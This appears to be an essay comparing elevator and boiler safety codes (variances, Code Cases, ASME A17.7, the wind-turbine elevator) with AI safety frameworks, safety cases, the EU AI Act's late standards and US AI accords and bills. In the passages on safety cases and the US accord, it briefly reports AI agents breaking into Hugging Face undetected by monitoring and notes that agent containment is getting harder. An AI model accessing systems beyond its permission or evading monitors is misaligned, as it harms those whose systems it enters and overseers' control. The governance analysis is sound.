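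A retrofit should be easier for AI than for elevators if the developer runs the model on its own servers, since one update reaches every user. The retrofit would still need testing, because Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Models that anyone can download are more like home elevators. The developer can publish a corrected version but doesn't know who has the old one and can't make them replace it.

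## How the codes admit new technology

When the Empire State Building opened in 1931, its elevators could run faster than the 700 feet per minute that New York City's building code allowed. The architects wanted speeds of up to 1,200 feet per minute so that people could reach the upper floors in a reasonable time. ASME traces the limit to 1911, when an operator rode in each car and stopped it at the floors by hand. The city based the limit on what a person could manage. The new elevators stopped automatically, so the limit no longer had much to do with safety.

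The elevator code committee and the city's own code committee had several members in common, and together they campaigned to persuade people that fast elevators were safe. The city agreed to change its code but could not finish before late 1931, months after the building was due to open on May 1. Otis therefore built the elevators for the higher speed and set them to run at 700 feet per minute. Once the law changed, Otis could readjust the electrical controls on 54 of them, and the city would inspect them again at the new speed. This account comes from two veterans of the committee and may be a little too favorable to it. Still, the solution was a good one, because nobody needed an exemption and the elevators carried passengers at the old speed before anyone ran them at the new one.

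The speed limit was a prescriptive rule, one that fixes the design. Compliance with such a rule is easy to check, but the rule can forbid a better machine that nobody had thought of when the committee wrote it. Prescriptive rules can also protect established companies. Elevator World's *A New Approach Necessary to Keep All New Lifts Safe and Reliable* points out that a standard sometimes favours the products of the people who helped to write it.

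A company whose design breaks a prescriptive rule can ask a jurisdiction for an exception, ask ASME for a Code Case, or wait for a new edition of the code. Since 2007, an elevator company has also been able to use a separate code for new technology, under which it must prove that its design is at least as safe as one that follows the rules.

### Variances and Code Cases

A variance is a jurisdiction's permission to depart from a rule in a particular installation. *Section 3002* of the California Code of Regulations lets whoever has custody of an elevator, normally the building's owner, apply for a variance. A manufacturer that sells a new kind of rope to a hundred buildings may therefore need a hundred variances.

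California handles these applications in bulk. The agenda for July 16, 2026, in the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Public and Business Meeting* (2026), listed 25 proposed variance decisions, all for elevators and all with a recommendation to grant. Docket numbers for the year had already reached 275. The applicants included San Francisco's airport, a university, a rescue mission and a flight school. Nine applicants wanted changes to older variances. For one of them, correcting a street number in Oakland from 1511 to 1507 took an application, a review by the state's workplace safety agency, a hearing and a written decision.

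A variance requires somebody to consider whether the new design is as safe as the old one. But when a board approves many exceptions to the same rule, the rule probably needs changing. Variances also depend on the local official's ability to judge the engineering, and a small town may have nobody who can assess a new kind of elevator rope.

A Code Case, which the elevator committee calls a case, is a ruling from the committee itself. Under ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2023), a case can permit new materials and methods, bring an urgent revision into force early, offer an alternative to an existing rule, or let people gain experience with a requirement before it enters the code. ASME tried out the boiler code's lower design margin this way. The applicant writes the case as a question and a reply, explains why it is needed, and says how urgent it is, for example because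 a project is already under way. The case takes effect as soon as public review is complete and the supervisory board approves it.

A case avoids the wait for a new edition and applies to every building at once. But ASME warns that not all jurisdictions or owners accept cases automatically, so the manufacturer may still have to persuade the local official.

### The wait for a new edition

ASME published nine editions of the elevator code between March 2001 and January 2026, on average 37 months apart. Some of that time passes after an edition is approved. The 2022 edition, for example, received final approval in December 2022, but ASME did not issue it until September 2023. The normal limit between approval and issue is six months, so ASME presumably had an extension. The edition took effect six months later, in March 2024, and jurisdictions still had to adopt it. The next edition came out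 on January 30, 2026.

The committee also stops taking new ideas long before it publishes. Elevator World's *NEII Provides Code Development Update* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the committee settled several editorial changes to the 2025 edition and had moved on to the 2028 edition. A good idea proposed that autumn would probably appear in the code about four years later.

The committee has worked much faster than this, issuing five supplements between April 1985 and April 1987, roughly one every six months. It published its last supplement in December 2009. Supplements may have been hard on the jurisdictions, since a state would have had to update its law twice a year to stay current. Long gaps also cause problems. The committee produced no full edition between 1937 and 1955, partly because of the war, and by then so much had changed that it rewrote the whole code, using 15 subcommittees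 with more than 150 members.

Even six months is a long time in AI. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder model on October 12, 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Two days later, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly caught up.

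Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 43 points in the 37 months between two editions of the elevator code, more than eight times the gap between the last two record scores. If a committee wrote detailed rules for one generation of models, the models would be very different by the time it published them.

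### A code for designs that break the rules

By the early 2000s, elevator companies had thinner steel ropes, synthetic-fibre ropes, and flat steel belts coated in rubbery plastic. The code covered none of them, so the companies had to apply for local variances. ASME set up a committee on new technology, which produced the *Performance-based safety code for elevators and escalators* (2007), known as A17.7. A performance-based rule specifies the required safety result and leaves the maker to prove that a design achieves it.

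A manufacturer can use A17.7 for a whole elevator, or follow the main code for most of it and use A17.7 for the parts that don't comply. It can't use A17.7 to get around electrical or building codes. Editions of the main code had long suggested that jurisdictions accept equally safe designs, but gave no method for deciding which designs were equally safe. The main code now recognises compliance with A17.7 as equivalent to compliance with its own rules.

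A17.7 centres on a list of global essential safety requirements, an approach that European elevator law had already adopted. The list groups most of the requirements by where a person could get hurt: beside the shaft, at the entrance, in the car, or while working on the equipment. Barkand faulted the early elevator code for naming devices but not the failures they guarded against, and the list corrects this.

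Experts took about two decades to agree on the list of what an elevator must achieve, even though they could start from detailed rules and most of a century of accidents. ISO set up a committee on elevators in 1979, when the world had at least ten major elevator standards. In 1983 a working group began comparing those of North America, Europe and Japan, and the comparisons came out between 1990 and 1996. The experts then used risk assessment to turn what they had learned into essential requirements.

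The list may still be incomplete. Elevator World criticises the ISO version for not requiring that the owner be given the instructions and special tools needed to maintain an unfamiliar design. This omission matters because the document is meant to admit new kinds of machine. A competent mechanic can work on an ordinary elevator without much help, but can't guess how a new kind of machine works.

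### One rope up a wind turbine

Technicians who service a wind turbine often ride up inside the tower in a small elevator that climbs a rope. The main code required an elevator to hang from at least two ropes, but Avanti Wind Systems' elevator hung from one. Elevator World's *AECO Certification as Applied to a Wind-Turbine Tower Elevator* describes how the design was certified under A17.7. Its author, John Koshak, sits on the elevator code committee and strongly favours the process.

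The manufacturer starts by listing every point where the design departs from the current code. Avanti did not know whether its motor's drive shaft had the required safety factor, because nobody had asked the supplier. For each departure, it then had to choose between changing the product and proving it safe. Many of the changes were easy. Avanti tested the shaft and the landing enclosures in front of a witness. Adding a second suspension rope would have been complicated and expensive, so Avanti had to justify using only one.

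Next, the manufacturer selects the essential requirements each departure affects. For the rope, the requirement is roughly that the suspension must not fail, and that the car must stay up if it does. An appendix to A17.7 sorts the main code's numerical rules under the essential requirement each one serves, so a designer can see what the two-rope rule was for. The designer also has to consider properties that the old rule ensured without stating. For example, a rule requiring steel ropes also guarantees a certain resistance to heat, which the maker of a fibre rope would have to prove separately.

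A team of people with different kinds of elevator experience then assesses the risks. For each hazard, they estimate how likely it is and how bad the result would be, and add protection until they consider the risk acceptable. Steel ropes, for example, wear out largely because they bend over wheels. A rope that carries a tenth of its rated strength is unlikely to fail after 10,000 bends, but a million bends would cause serious wear. An ordinary commercial elevator makes about 2,500 trips a month, but technicians use a turbine elevator so rarely that 5,000 trips would take nearly 20 years.

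The team did not rely on light use alone, because technicians can make more trips than expected. The owner must replace the rope after 250 hours of use or five years, whichever comes first. At the usual rate, a five-year-old rope will have made only about a quarter of those 5,000 trips. Owners of ordinary elevators, by contrast, can keep a rope until it is damaged, becomes too thin or has too many broken wires.

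The turbine elevator also has a separate safety rope, which carries no load. If the main rope fails or the car goes too fast, a device on the car grips the safety rope and stops the car. This is arguably better than the arrangement the code required, because two ropes that share a load bend and wear out together, whereas the safety rope should be nearly as good as new when somebody needs it.

The manufacturer puts the tests, drawings, risk assessment and maintenance plans in a single file and submits it to an accredited certifier. In 2012 North America had three such certifiers: Underwriters Laboratories, TÜV SÜD America and Liftinstituut. The certifier replies with a list of gaps. It may ask for another test or a different safeguard, or point out a hazard that the team overlooked, and the manufacturer's answers can reveal further gaps. The certifier issues a certificate only after the two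 sides have closed all of them. It then makes random visits to the factory to check that the product still matches the file.

The manufacturer pays the certifier, which may bias the certifier toward approval. Koshak compares certifiers to colleges, which get paid whether or not the student graduates, and argues that elevators are too small a part of the certifiers' business to be worth a scandal. That is reasonable, but a manufacturer can choose a certifier it expects to grant approval, just as students look for colleges where they expect to graduate.

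The single rope also had to satisfy people whom Avanti was not paying. When the elevator committee proposed rules for wind-turbine elevators for the 2013 edition, some commenters objected to the single rope. They were satisfied once the proposal included the same replacement limits and safety rope. From then on, another manufacturer could build a single-rope turbine elevator by following the main code. ASME later moved these rules into a separate code, A17.8.

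Coated belts also became ordinary. The 2010 edition of the main code and a new standard for ropes and belts set out how to test the belts and when to replace them. New York adopted both, and the Empire State Building's owners replaced the steel ropes with flat belts when they modernised its elevators in the 2010s.

### The second edition of A17.7

A17.7 has been revised only once. The new edition, dated 2025, replaced the first in January 2026 and runs to 218 pages, up from 140. The main change, according to CSA Group's *Performance-based safety code for elevators and escalators* (2025), is that it now covers escalators and moving walks. The first edition covered only elevators, despite its title. Makers of dumbwaiters and material lifts must still follow the main code.

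The first edition lasted almost 19 years, during which ASME revised the main code five times. A requirement such as "the car must stay up if the suspension fails" applies to a plastic-coated belt as well as a steel rope, so it would naturally outlast rules about parts. But a code that few companies use also needs little revision, which may partly explain the long interval.

### Safety frameworks and safety cases

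AI developers already produce documents that look a bit like an A17.7 file. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities the company would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will then apply. Some researchers want developers to also write a safety case for each model, which is what Bloomfield and Rushby call an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls for a review of a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels.

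*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for a model's safety into four types. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The argument from inability is the simplest. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) works it out for cyberattacks. The developer describes how a model might help an attacker, derives test tasks from those descriptions, and shows that the model fails them.

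The argument that a model is incapable of causing harm weakens as models improve. Once OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company could hardly claim that they were incapable of a cyberattack. It would have to argue that its controls are good enough, which is much harder to show after a breach that its monitoring missed.

The steps of A17.7 make it easier to see what AI developers have and what they lack:

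| Step in A17.7 | Closest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List departures from the main code | None | A main code |
| Select essential safety requirements | Each developer's list of dangerous capabilities | Agreement on the result required |
| Assess the risks | Capability tests and simulated attacks | Failure rates from long use |
| Compile the evidence | Safety cases and reports on individual models | A common standard of proof |
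| Get an accredited certifier's approval | Review by outside evaluators | Accreditation and the power to refuse a certificate |
| Monitor production | Monitoring of use and tests of new versions | Routine outside checks that the model in use is the one tested |

The first row describes the most serious problem. Avanti's certifier had to decide whether one rope with strict replacement limits and a safety rope was at least as safe as two ropes. That question is difficult, but it is a comparison with a design engineers know a lot about. An AI developer has no accepted design to compare its model with, so it has to show that the model is safe enough in absolute terms. At present, the developer largely decides for itself how safe that is.

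The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) fills part of the second row by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This starts a shared list of essential requirements, but each developer still sets its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable, as if each elevator company set its own acceptable rate of falls.

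### Looking for a baseline

The simplest baseline for a new AI model is an older one. The EU code of practice lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must not outscore the reference model by more than a negligible margin on the relevant capability benchmarks. This makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it cannot help with a model that is more capable than any before it, which is the kind that most needs a safety case.

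A looser comparison would let in more models, but if regulators allowed each one to be slightly more dangerous than the last, ten releases could add up to a large increase in risk that nobody had approved. Competition could have the same effect. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions are sensible, but an elevator certifier would not accept a weaker rope because a competitor sold one, even under similar conditions.

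Another possible baseline is what people can do without the model. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a task related to, say, making a pathogen. This baseline doesn't drift with each release, as long as the second group gets no help from AI. It works for assessing misuse by people, but not for assessing an agent that acts on its own. A government would also still have to decide how much uplift to allow.

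Until people agree on a baseline, writers of AI standards could borrow more from the turbine elevator's approval than from A17.7 as a whole. The certifier approved a single rope only for a lightly used elevator, with a spare that would catch the car and a date by which the owner had to discard the rope. A regulator could similarly approve an AI agent for one job, such as fixing bugs on an isolated computer, with an independent way to stop it. The approval could expire after six months, or sooner if the developer gave the agent new tools. An expiry date would suit AI particularly well because attackers keep getting better.

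The Empire State solution might also work for some models. A developer could release one with tight limits on its tools, spending or number of users, and raise the limits after an inspection. But Otis knew what its elevators would do at 1,200 feet per minute, while a developer doesn't fully know what its model could do without limits. Also, only someone with access to the controls could change the elevators' speed, whereas users can sometimes get around a model's refusals with certain prompts. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, users can also remove many of the limits.

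### Faster drafting at NIST

A route like A17.7 would eventually need a main code beside it, and NIST is trying to speed up the first stage of writing one. A standards committee normally begins with a proposal and debates for months or years before it has a full text. Under the "Zero Drafts" project, announced in March 2025, NIST collects suggestions from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a thorough first draft and gives it to a standards body, which puts it through the usual process. The initial topics included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. NIST published an outline for the testing standard in July 2025. In February 2026, it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents.

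NIST's zero drafts resemble its work as the Bureau of Standards, when Oakes and Dickinson drafted elevator interlock rules for ASME's committee. But Oakes and Dickinson could also supply evidence from thousands of landings, and a zero draft based mainly on comments will be weaker. A zero draft also doesn't shorten the ballots and public reviews that follow, and an ISO standard commonly takes about three years. The outline on testing describes how to plan and carry out tests but sets no pass marks, so it would not provide the missing baseline.

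The draft on documentation may be more useful in the short run. Avanti could not complete even the first step of A17.7 until it found out whether its supplier's shaft was strong enough. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model has the same problem on a larger scale. With a standard list of what the developer must disclose, it would at least know what to ask.

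## How a private code becomes law

A published standard binds nobody until a government adopts it. In February 1904, fire crews from other cities came to help fight a huge fire in Baltimore, and many could not connect their hoses to the hydrants. Elevator World reports that the country had more than 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling. Manufacturers liked this variety because it made it hard for fire departments to switch suppliers, and few cities saw a reason to adopt a standard. A voluntary national standard for couplings and hydrants came out in 1905, but a century later many large cities still had hydrants that did not match it. Standardization worked better for boilers and elevators because states and cities made the codes compulsory.

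### Naming an edition

A jurisdiction usually adopts a code through incorporation by reference. It passes a short rule that names the document and the edition, such as "ASME A17.1-2016", instead of copying hundreds of pages into its own law. Inspectors can enforce the code from the date the rule takes effect. The jurisdiction can also leave out sections or add its own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, names the editions of the ASME boiler code that apply to reactors and adds conditions where it wants different requirements. Since 1995, federal law has required agencies to use consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own.

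Because each jurisdiction chooses its own edition, elevator law varies from state to state. Washington adopted the 2016 edition of the elevator code in October 2018, 23 months after ASME published it. California adopted the 2004 edition in May 2008 and was still applying it to new elevators at the start of 2025, though ASME had issued six newer editions by then. The 2004 edition calls for steel ropes at least three-eighths of an inch thick, so manufacturers of coated belts and thinner ropes have had to ask California for a variance building by building, even though the main code has had rules for belts since 2010. This probably explains much of the state's long queue of variance applications.

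The lag also affects safety. The four-inch limit on the gap between a home elevator's doors appeared in the 2016 edition but became law in Washington nearly two years later. In a state that kept an older edition, a builder could legally keep installing elevators with a five-inch gap. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission declined to write a federal rule, it had counted on states to adopt the new limit.

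States have some good reasons to adopt new editions slowly. Officials must take public comments, rewrite their local amendments to fit the new text and train inspectors, and a builder doesn't want the rules to change between the drawings and the inspection. If most changes in an edition are small, skipping that edition does little harm. States would have less time to adopt a standard for AI models. A lag of 23 months, fairly quick for an elevator code, could leave inspectors applying rules written for models that hardly anyone still uses.

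### The latest edition

A legislature could avoid the lag by requiring compliance with "the latest edition" of a code, so that the law changes whenever the committee publishes a new one. Federal agencies can't do this, because the rules for publishing federal regulations limit incorporation by reference to the approved edition.

The objection is that lawmakers would be handing their power to people nobody elected. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled on such a case in 2017, in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*. A 1996 state law required doctors to rate injured workers' impairment with the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. A worker rated below 50 per cent could lose benefits after 500 weeks. The guide was in its fourth edition when the law passed, but a doctor used the sixth to rate Mary Ann Protz at 10 per cent. The court struck the provision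 down because the legislature had let a private association change the formula without setting any principles to guide it. The next year, the legislature named the sixth edition in a new law and lowered the threshold to 35 per cent.

Other courts disagree. New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a similar provision in 1996, so whether a state may adopt future editions depends partly on the state. Even if the sixth edition was medically sounder than the fourth, Pennsylvania's court has the better argument, because workers who lost benefits had no elected official to blame for the change. *Hydrolevel* gives another reason for caution, since two volunteers did damage with just an unofficial letter about the boiler code, and under automatic adoption a committee could change the law itself.

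As a compromise, a new edition could take effect after, say, six months unless a state board objects. The committee would still draft it, and a named official would be responsible for allowing it to take effect. Ohio took a related approach to computer security in 2018, giving companies that follow certain frameworks, including one from NIST, a defence if they are sued over a data breach. When NIST revises its framework, companies that rely on it have a year to adopt the changes.

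### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies pay for much of their work by selling copies of their standards, so people may have to buy the rules they are legally required to follow. Carl Malamud, who runs the non-profit Public.Resource.Org, bought standards that governments had made law and posted them online for free. In 2013 three standards bodies sued: ASTM (which covers materials and testing), the National Fire Protection Association, and a society of heating and cooling engineers.

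The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for Malamud's group in September 2023. *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* held that posting these standards for free was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows copying for certain purposes. The group made no money from the copies and was telling the public what the law was. It had to copy whole standards because the whole text was binding. The standards bodies argued that free copies would ruin their sales, but they produced little evidence of harm even though the documents had been online for years. They could also keep selling newer editions that no government had adopted yet. Edition lag is bad for safety, but it helps protect these sales because the free copy is often the old edition.

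The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. Another federal appeals court had ruled in 2002 that it does, in a case about a model building code that two small Texas towns had adopted. The 2023 ruling also did not cover businesses. In October 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, a company that sells tools for searching building codes, to take down ASTM standards while ASTM's lawsuit against it continued, and ASTM appealed.

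The Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress, would let standards bodies keep their copyright in standards that become law if they put the text online for anyone to read for free. It won a majority in the House of Representatives in July 2024 but fell short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Free online reading would be enough for a parent who wants to look up the gap allowed between elevator doors, but less useful to a researcher who wants to copy and compare the rules of fifty states.

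In Europe, Malamud's group and an Irish organisation, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the Commission had to release them, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and the public's interest in seeing the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interest. The court avoided the copyright question too. ISO and IEC later sued the Commission over the release of standards that contain their text. Their lawsuit matters for AI because JTC 21, the European committee, draws on ISO and IEC documents.

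The Commission has been less open about drafts. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited copyright as one reason for not publishing JTC 21's minutes. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), sells the committee's draft on risk management from €173.40. That price would matter little to an AI company but might matter to someone who wants to know why a hiring program rejected them.

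### The European method for lifts and pressure vessels

In most of North America the code is the law, so a design that breaks it needs special permission. European law separates the required safety result from the engineering used to achieve it. According to Elevator World, the older prescriptive standards held back almost every important innovation in lifts until the mid-1990s.

The EU put only essential health and safety requirements in the law, starting with a directive on machinery in 1989 and extending to lifts in 1995. European standards bodies then write the details in harmonised standards, such as EN 81-20 for lifts. A manufacturer can follow the standard and be presumed to comply, or prove directly that an unusual design meets the law. ASME adopted much the same idea for unusual elevators in A17.7, twelve years after the Lifts Directive.

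The law also requires manufacturers to first try to design a hazard out, then guard against whatever remains, and only then warn the user. A company that sold a lift with an exposed gear and a warning sign would fail this requirement, even if the sign were clear.

The presumption that equipment built to a standard meets the law is reliable only if the standard covers what the law requires. Elevator World reported in 2019 that experts were still debating how to amend EN 81-20 to specify the maintenance instructions and tools an owner must receive. The law already required manufacturers to supply these, so following the standard exactly was not quite enough to comply.

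"Essential requirements" sounds vague, but the European laws on these machines can be surprisingly specific. The Lifts Directive requires at least two independent ropes or chains if a car hangs from them. The Pressure Equipment Directive contains figures that apply as a general rule unless the maker can show that another approach is equally safe:

| Subject | Figure in the Pressure Equipment Directive |
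|---|---|
| Allowable stress, for many common steels | The lower of two-thirds of yield strength and tensile strength divided by 2.4 |
| Joint efficiency of welds | 1 if fully examined, 0.85 if spot-checked, 0.7 if only looked at |
| Water test | At least 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure, or more for some hot vessels |

The joint efficiencies are the same three that ASME uses, so manufacturers could work out much of what the directive demanded without any harmonised standard. Manufacturers also had national codes that engineers had used for decades. The European standard for unfired pressure vessels, EN 13445, came out in 2002, the same year the directive became mandatory. A delay would have inconvenienced manufacturers, but they would still have known how thick to make a vessel's walls.

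### The AI Act's late standards

The EU's AI Act uses the same method for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Neither the Act nor any older national code specifies that level, so a company that wants to know whether its hiring program is accurate enough depends on the standards far more than a boilermaker did.

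The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the emergency measures that the two standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, the national bodies could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the committee set strict time limits for resolving comments.

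ASME's procedure requires a committee to answer a relevant objection before the rule can pass. The European shortcut could allow a faulty text to be published even if someone had correctly objected to it. That is tolerable for a standard on keeping logs but riskier for one on cybersecurity, because companies that follow the text would be presumed to comply with the law until someone corrected the text.

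The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only once the standards and other guidance were ready, with latest start dates in December 2027 and August 2028. This plan would have given the standards committee a good deal of control over when the rules began. Companies with employees on the committee could have delayed the start by drafting slowly. This was a bad incentive, whether or not anyone planned to act on it.

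Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, other guidance, and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the Act. The EU published the regulation on July 24, 2026, nine days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that their competitors could put off spending for another 16 months.

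COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's guide, notes that lifts are in the second group. The amended Act treats a component as a safety component only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce a danger. An AI program that sends lift cars to the right floors faster would not count, but one that detects whether a child is standing between the doors probably would.

The European Union regulation also explains that, under the Act, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The elevator code treats old elevators similarly, but AI products change so often that most would soon lose the exemption, unless companies avoid improvements to keep it. Each postponement of the date also lets more products qualify.

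### Where the drafts stand

The Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists five foundational standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Only one was finished by late October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, listed the main drafts in July, and other records show what has happened to some of them since:

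| Subject | Document | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal on October 14 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry in Germany ended on November 11, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Went to enquiry on May 7, 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | In development in July 2026 |
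| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias, and quality of datasets | prEN 18283 and 18284 | In development in July 2026 |

The cybersecurity draft reached its enquiry more than eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The risk-management draft is unlikely to be published as a standard by the end of 2026, because its drafters have only just received the German comments. The committee had published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists by July.

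CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality-management standard in July with the words "This standard changes everything." Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard only in October, when the Commission cited it. That was almost three and a half years after the original request. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how the company works, which is probably why it was ready first.

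Even when all the standards are finished, they may not set limits on acceptable risk. The risk-management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to a summary from DIN, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The elected governments that could have set those levels in the Act did not do so either. Each provider would therefore choose its own limit, and one that chose a lenient limit and documented it well might still be presumed to have managed its risks properly. An authority could challenge that choice but would have no numerical limit to cite.

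Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice and calls it comparable to a harmonised standard, but according to the European Parliament's research note, only harmonised standards give a presumption of compliance. The developers' duties have nevertheless applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, without the standards that were supposed to explain the law.

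### American promises, laws and bills

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

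The accord had no dates until the White House announced some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to convene an independent board committee to review whether it is keeping its promises.

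The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description fits the break-in at Hugging Face. But the White House calls the documents due in January "minimum internal standards", which leaves open who sets the minimum and whether it will be the same for all six companies. The companies have less than two months to write them, about as long as an ASME committee can take for one ballot and a round of objections. Six private documents written in that time could be useful, especially if the companies publish them, but they would not be consensus standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering giving the accord legal force. If it does so before anyone combines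 the six documents into one, it could enforce a different rule against each company.

Some states refer to existing AI frameworks instead. A Texas law in force since January 1, 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, the wording that failed in Pennsylvania. That wording is easier to justify in Texas because NIST is a public agency and the framework only offers companies a defence, so nobody loses benefits when NIST revises it.

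Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered similar protection to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they take national and international standards into account.

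These provisions encourage companies to use the frameworks, and a state can pass them without waiting for a better document. But neither document sets a pass mark for a model. A judge in Texas would have to decide what it means to "substantially" comply with guidance that was never meant as a test. If a company can earn legal protection with good paperwork, the law may even make the public slightly worse off, because someone harmed by the company's model would find it harder to win a lawsuit.

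As of December 4, 2026, Congress was considering several stronger bills but had passed none of them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

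A requirement for approval binds a developer even without a standard, since the developer can't release the model until an official approves it. But without written criteria, the official would be in much the same position as the steamboat inspectors of 1838. Two evaluators could disagree about the same model, and a developer refused approval could reasonably ask which rule it had broken. The bill's sponsors would need somebody to write criteria soon after it passed, and 18 months is about half the time Europe took to get its first AI standard into the Official Journal.

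### A law without its standard

The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were missing, but a government can also leave a law in force without enforcing it. Denmark seems to have done this with a European law that requires products and websites to be usable by disabled people. W3C's *Nordic Accessibility Community Group meeting* (2026), a set of notes from February, records that the Danish safety authority was monitoring 86 websites, 16 products and 26 companies, and was relying on dialogue rather than active enforcement until the harmonised standards were in place. Meeting notes are weak evidence of official policy, but if these are accurate, a Danish company that ignored the law was better off, at least for a while, than one that paid to follow it.

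Postponement is more honest than this, but it doesn't solve the problem. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and that its changes to the Act are mostly cosmetic. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much, but someone who thinks it demands too little could also argue that the delay only gains time. If the standards are late again in 2027, the EU will have to choose between another delay and a law that companies don't know how to follow. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the delay was meant to give policymakers time to produce standards, tools and guidelines, so a second delay would be hard to defend.

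If the standards are late or inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", and companies that follow them get the same presumption of compliance. Massachusetts did much the same with its boiler rules of 1908, which gave ASME a working example to improve on. The Commission could probably write specifications for logging or documentation fairly soon. It would struggle to specify an acceptable error rate for a hiring program, but it has a better claim to make that decision than JTC 21 does, because it answers to an elected parliament.

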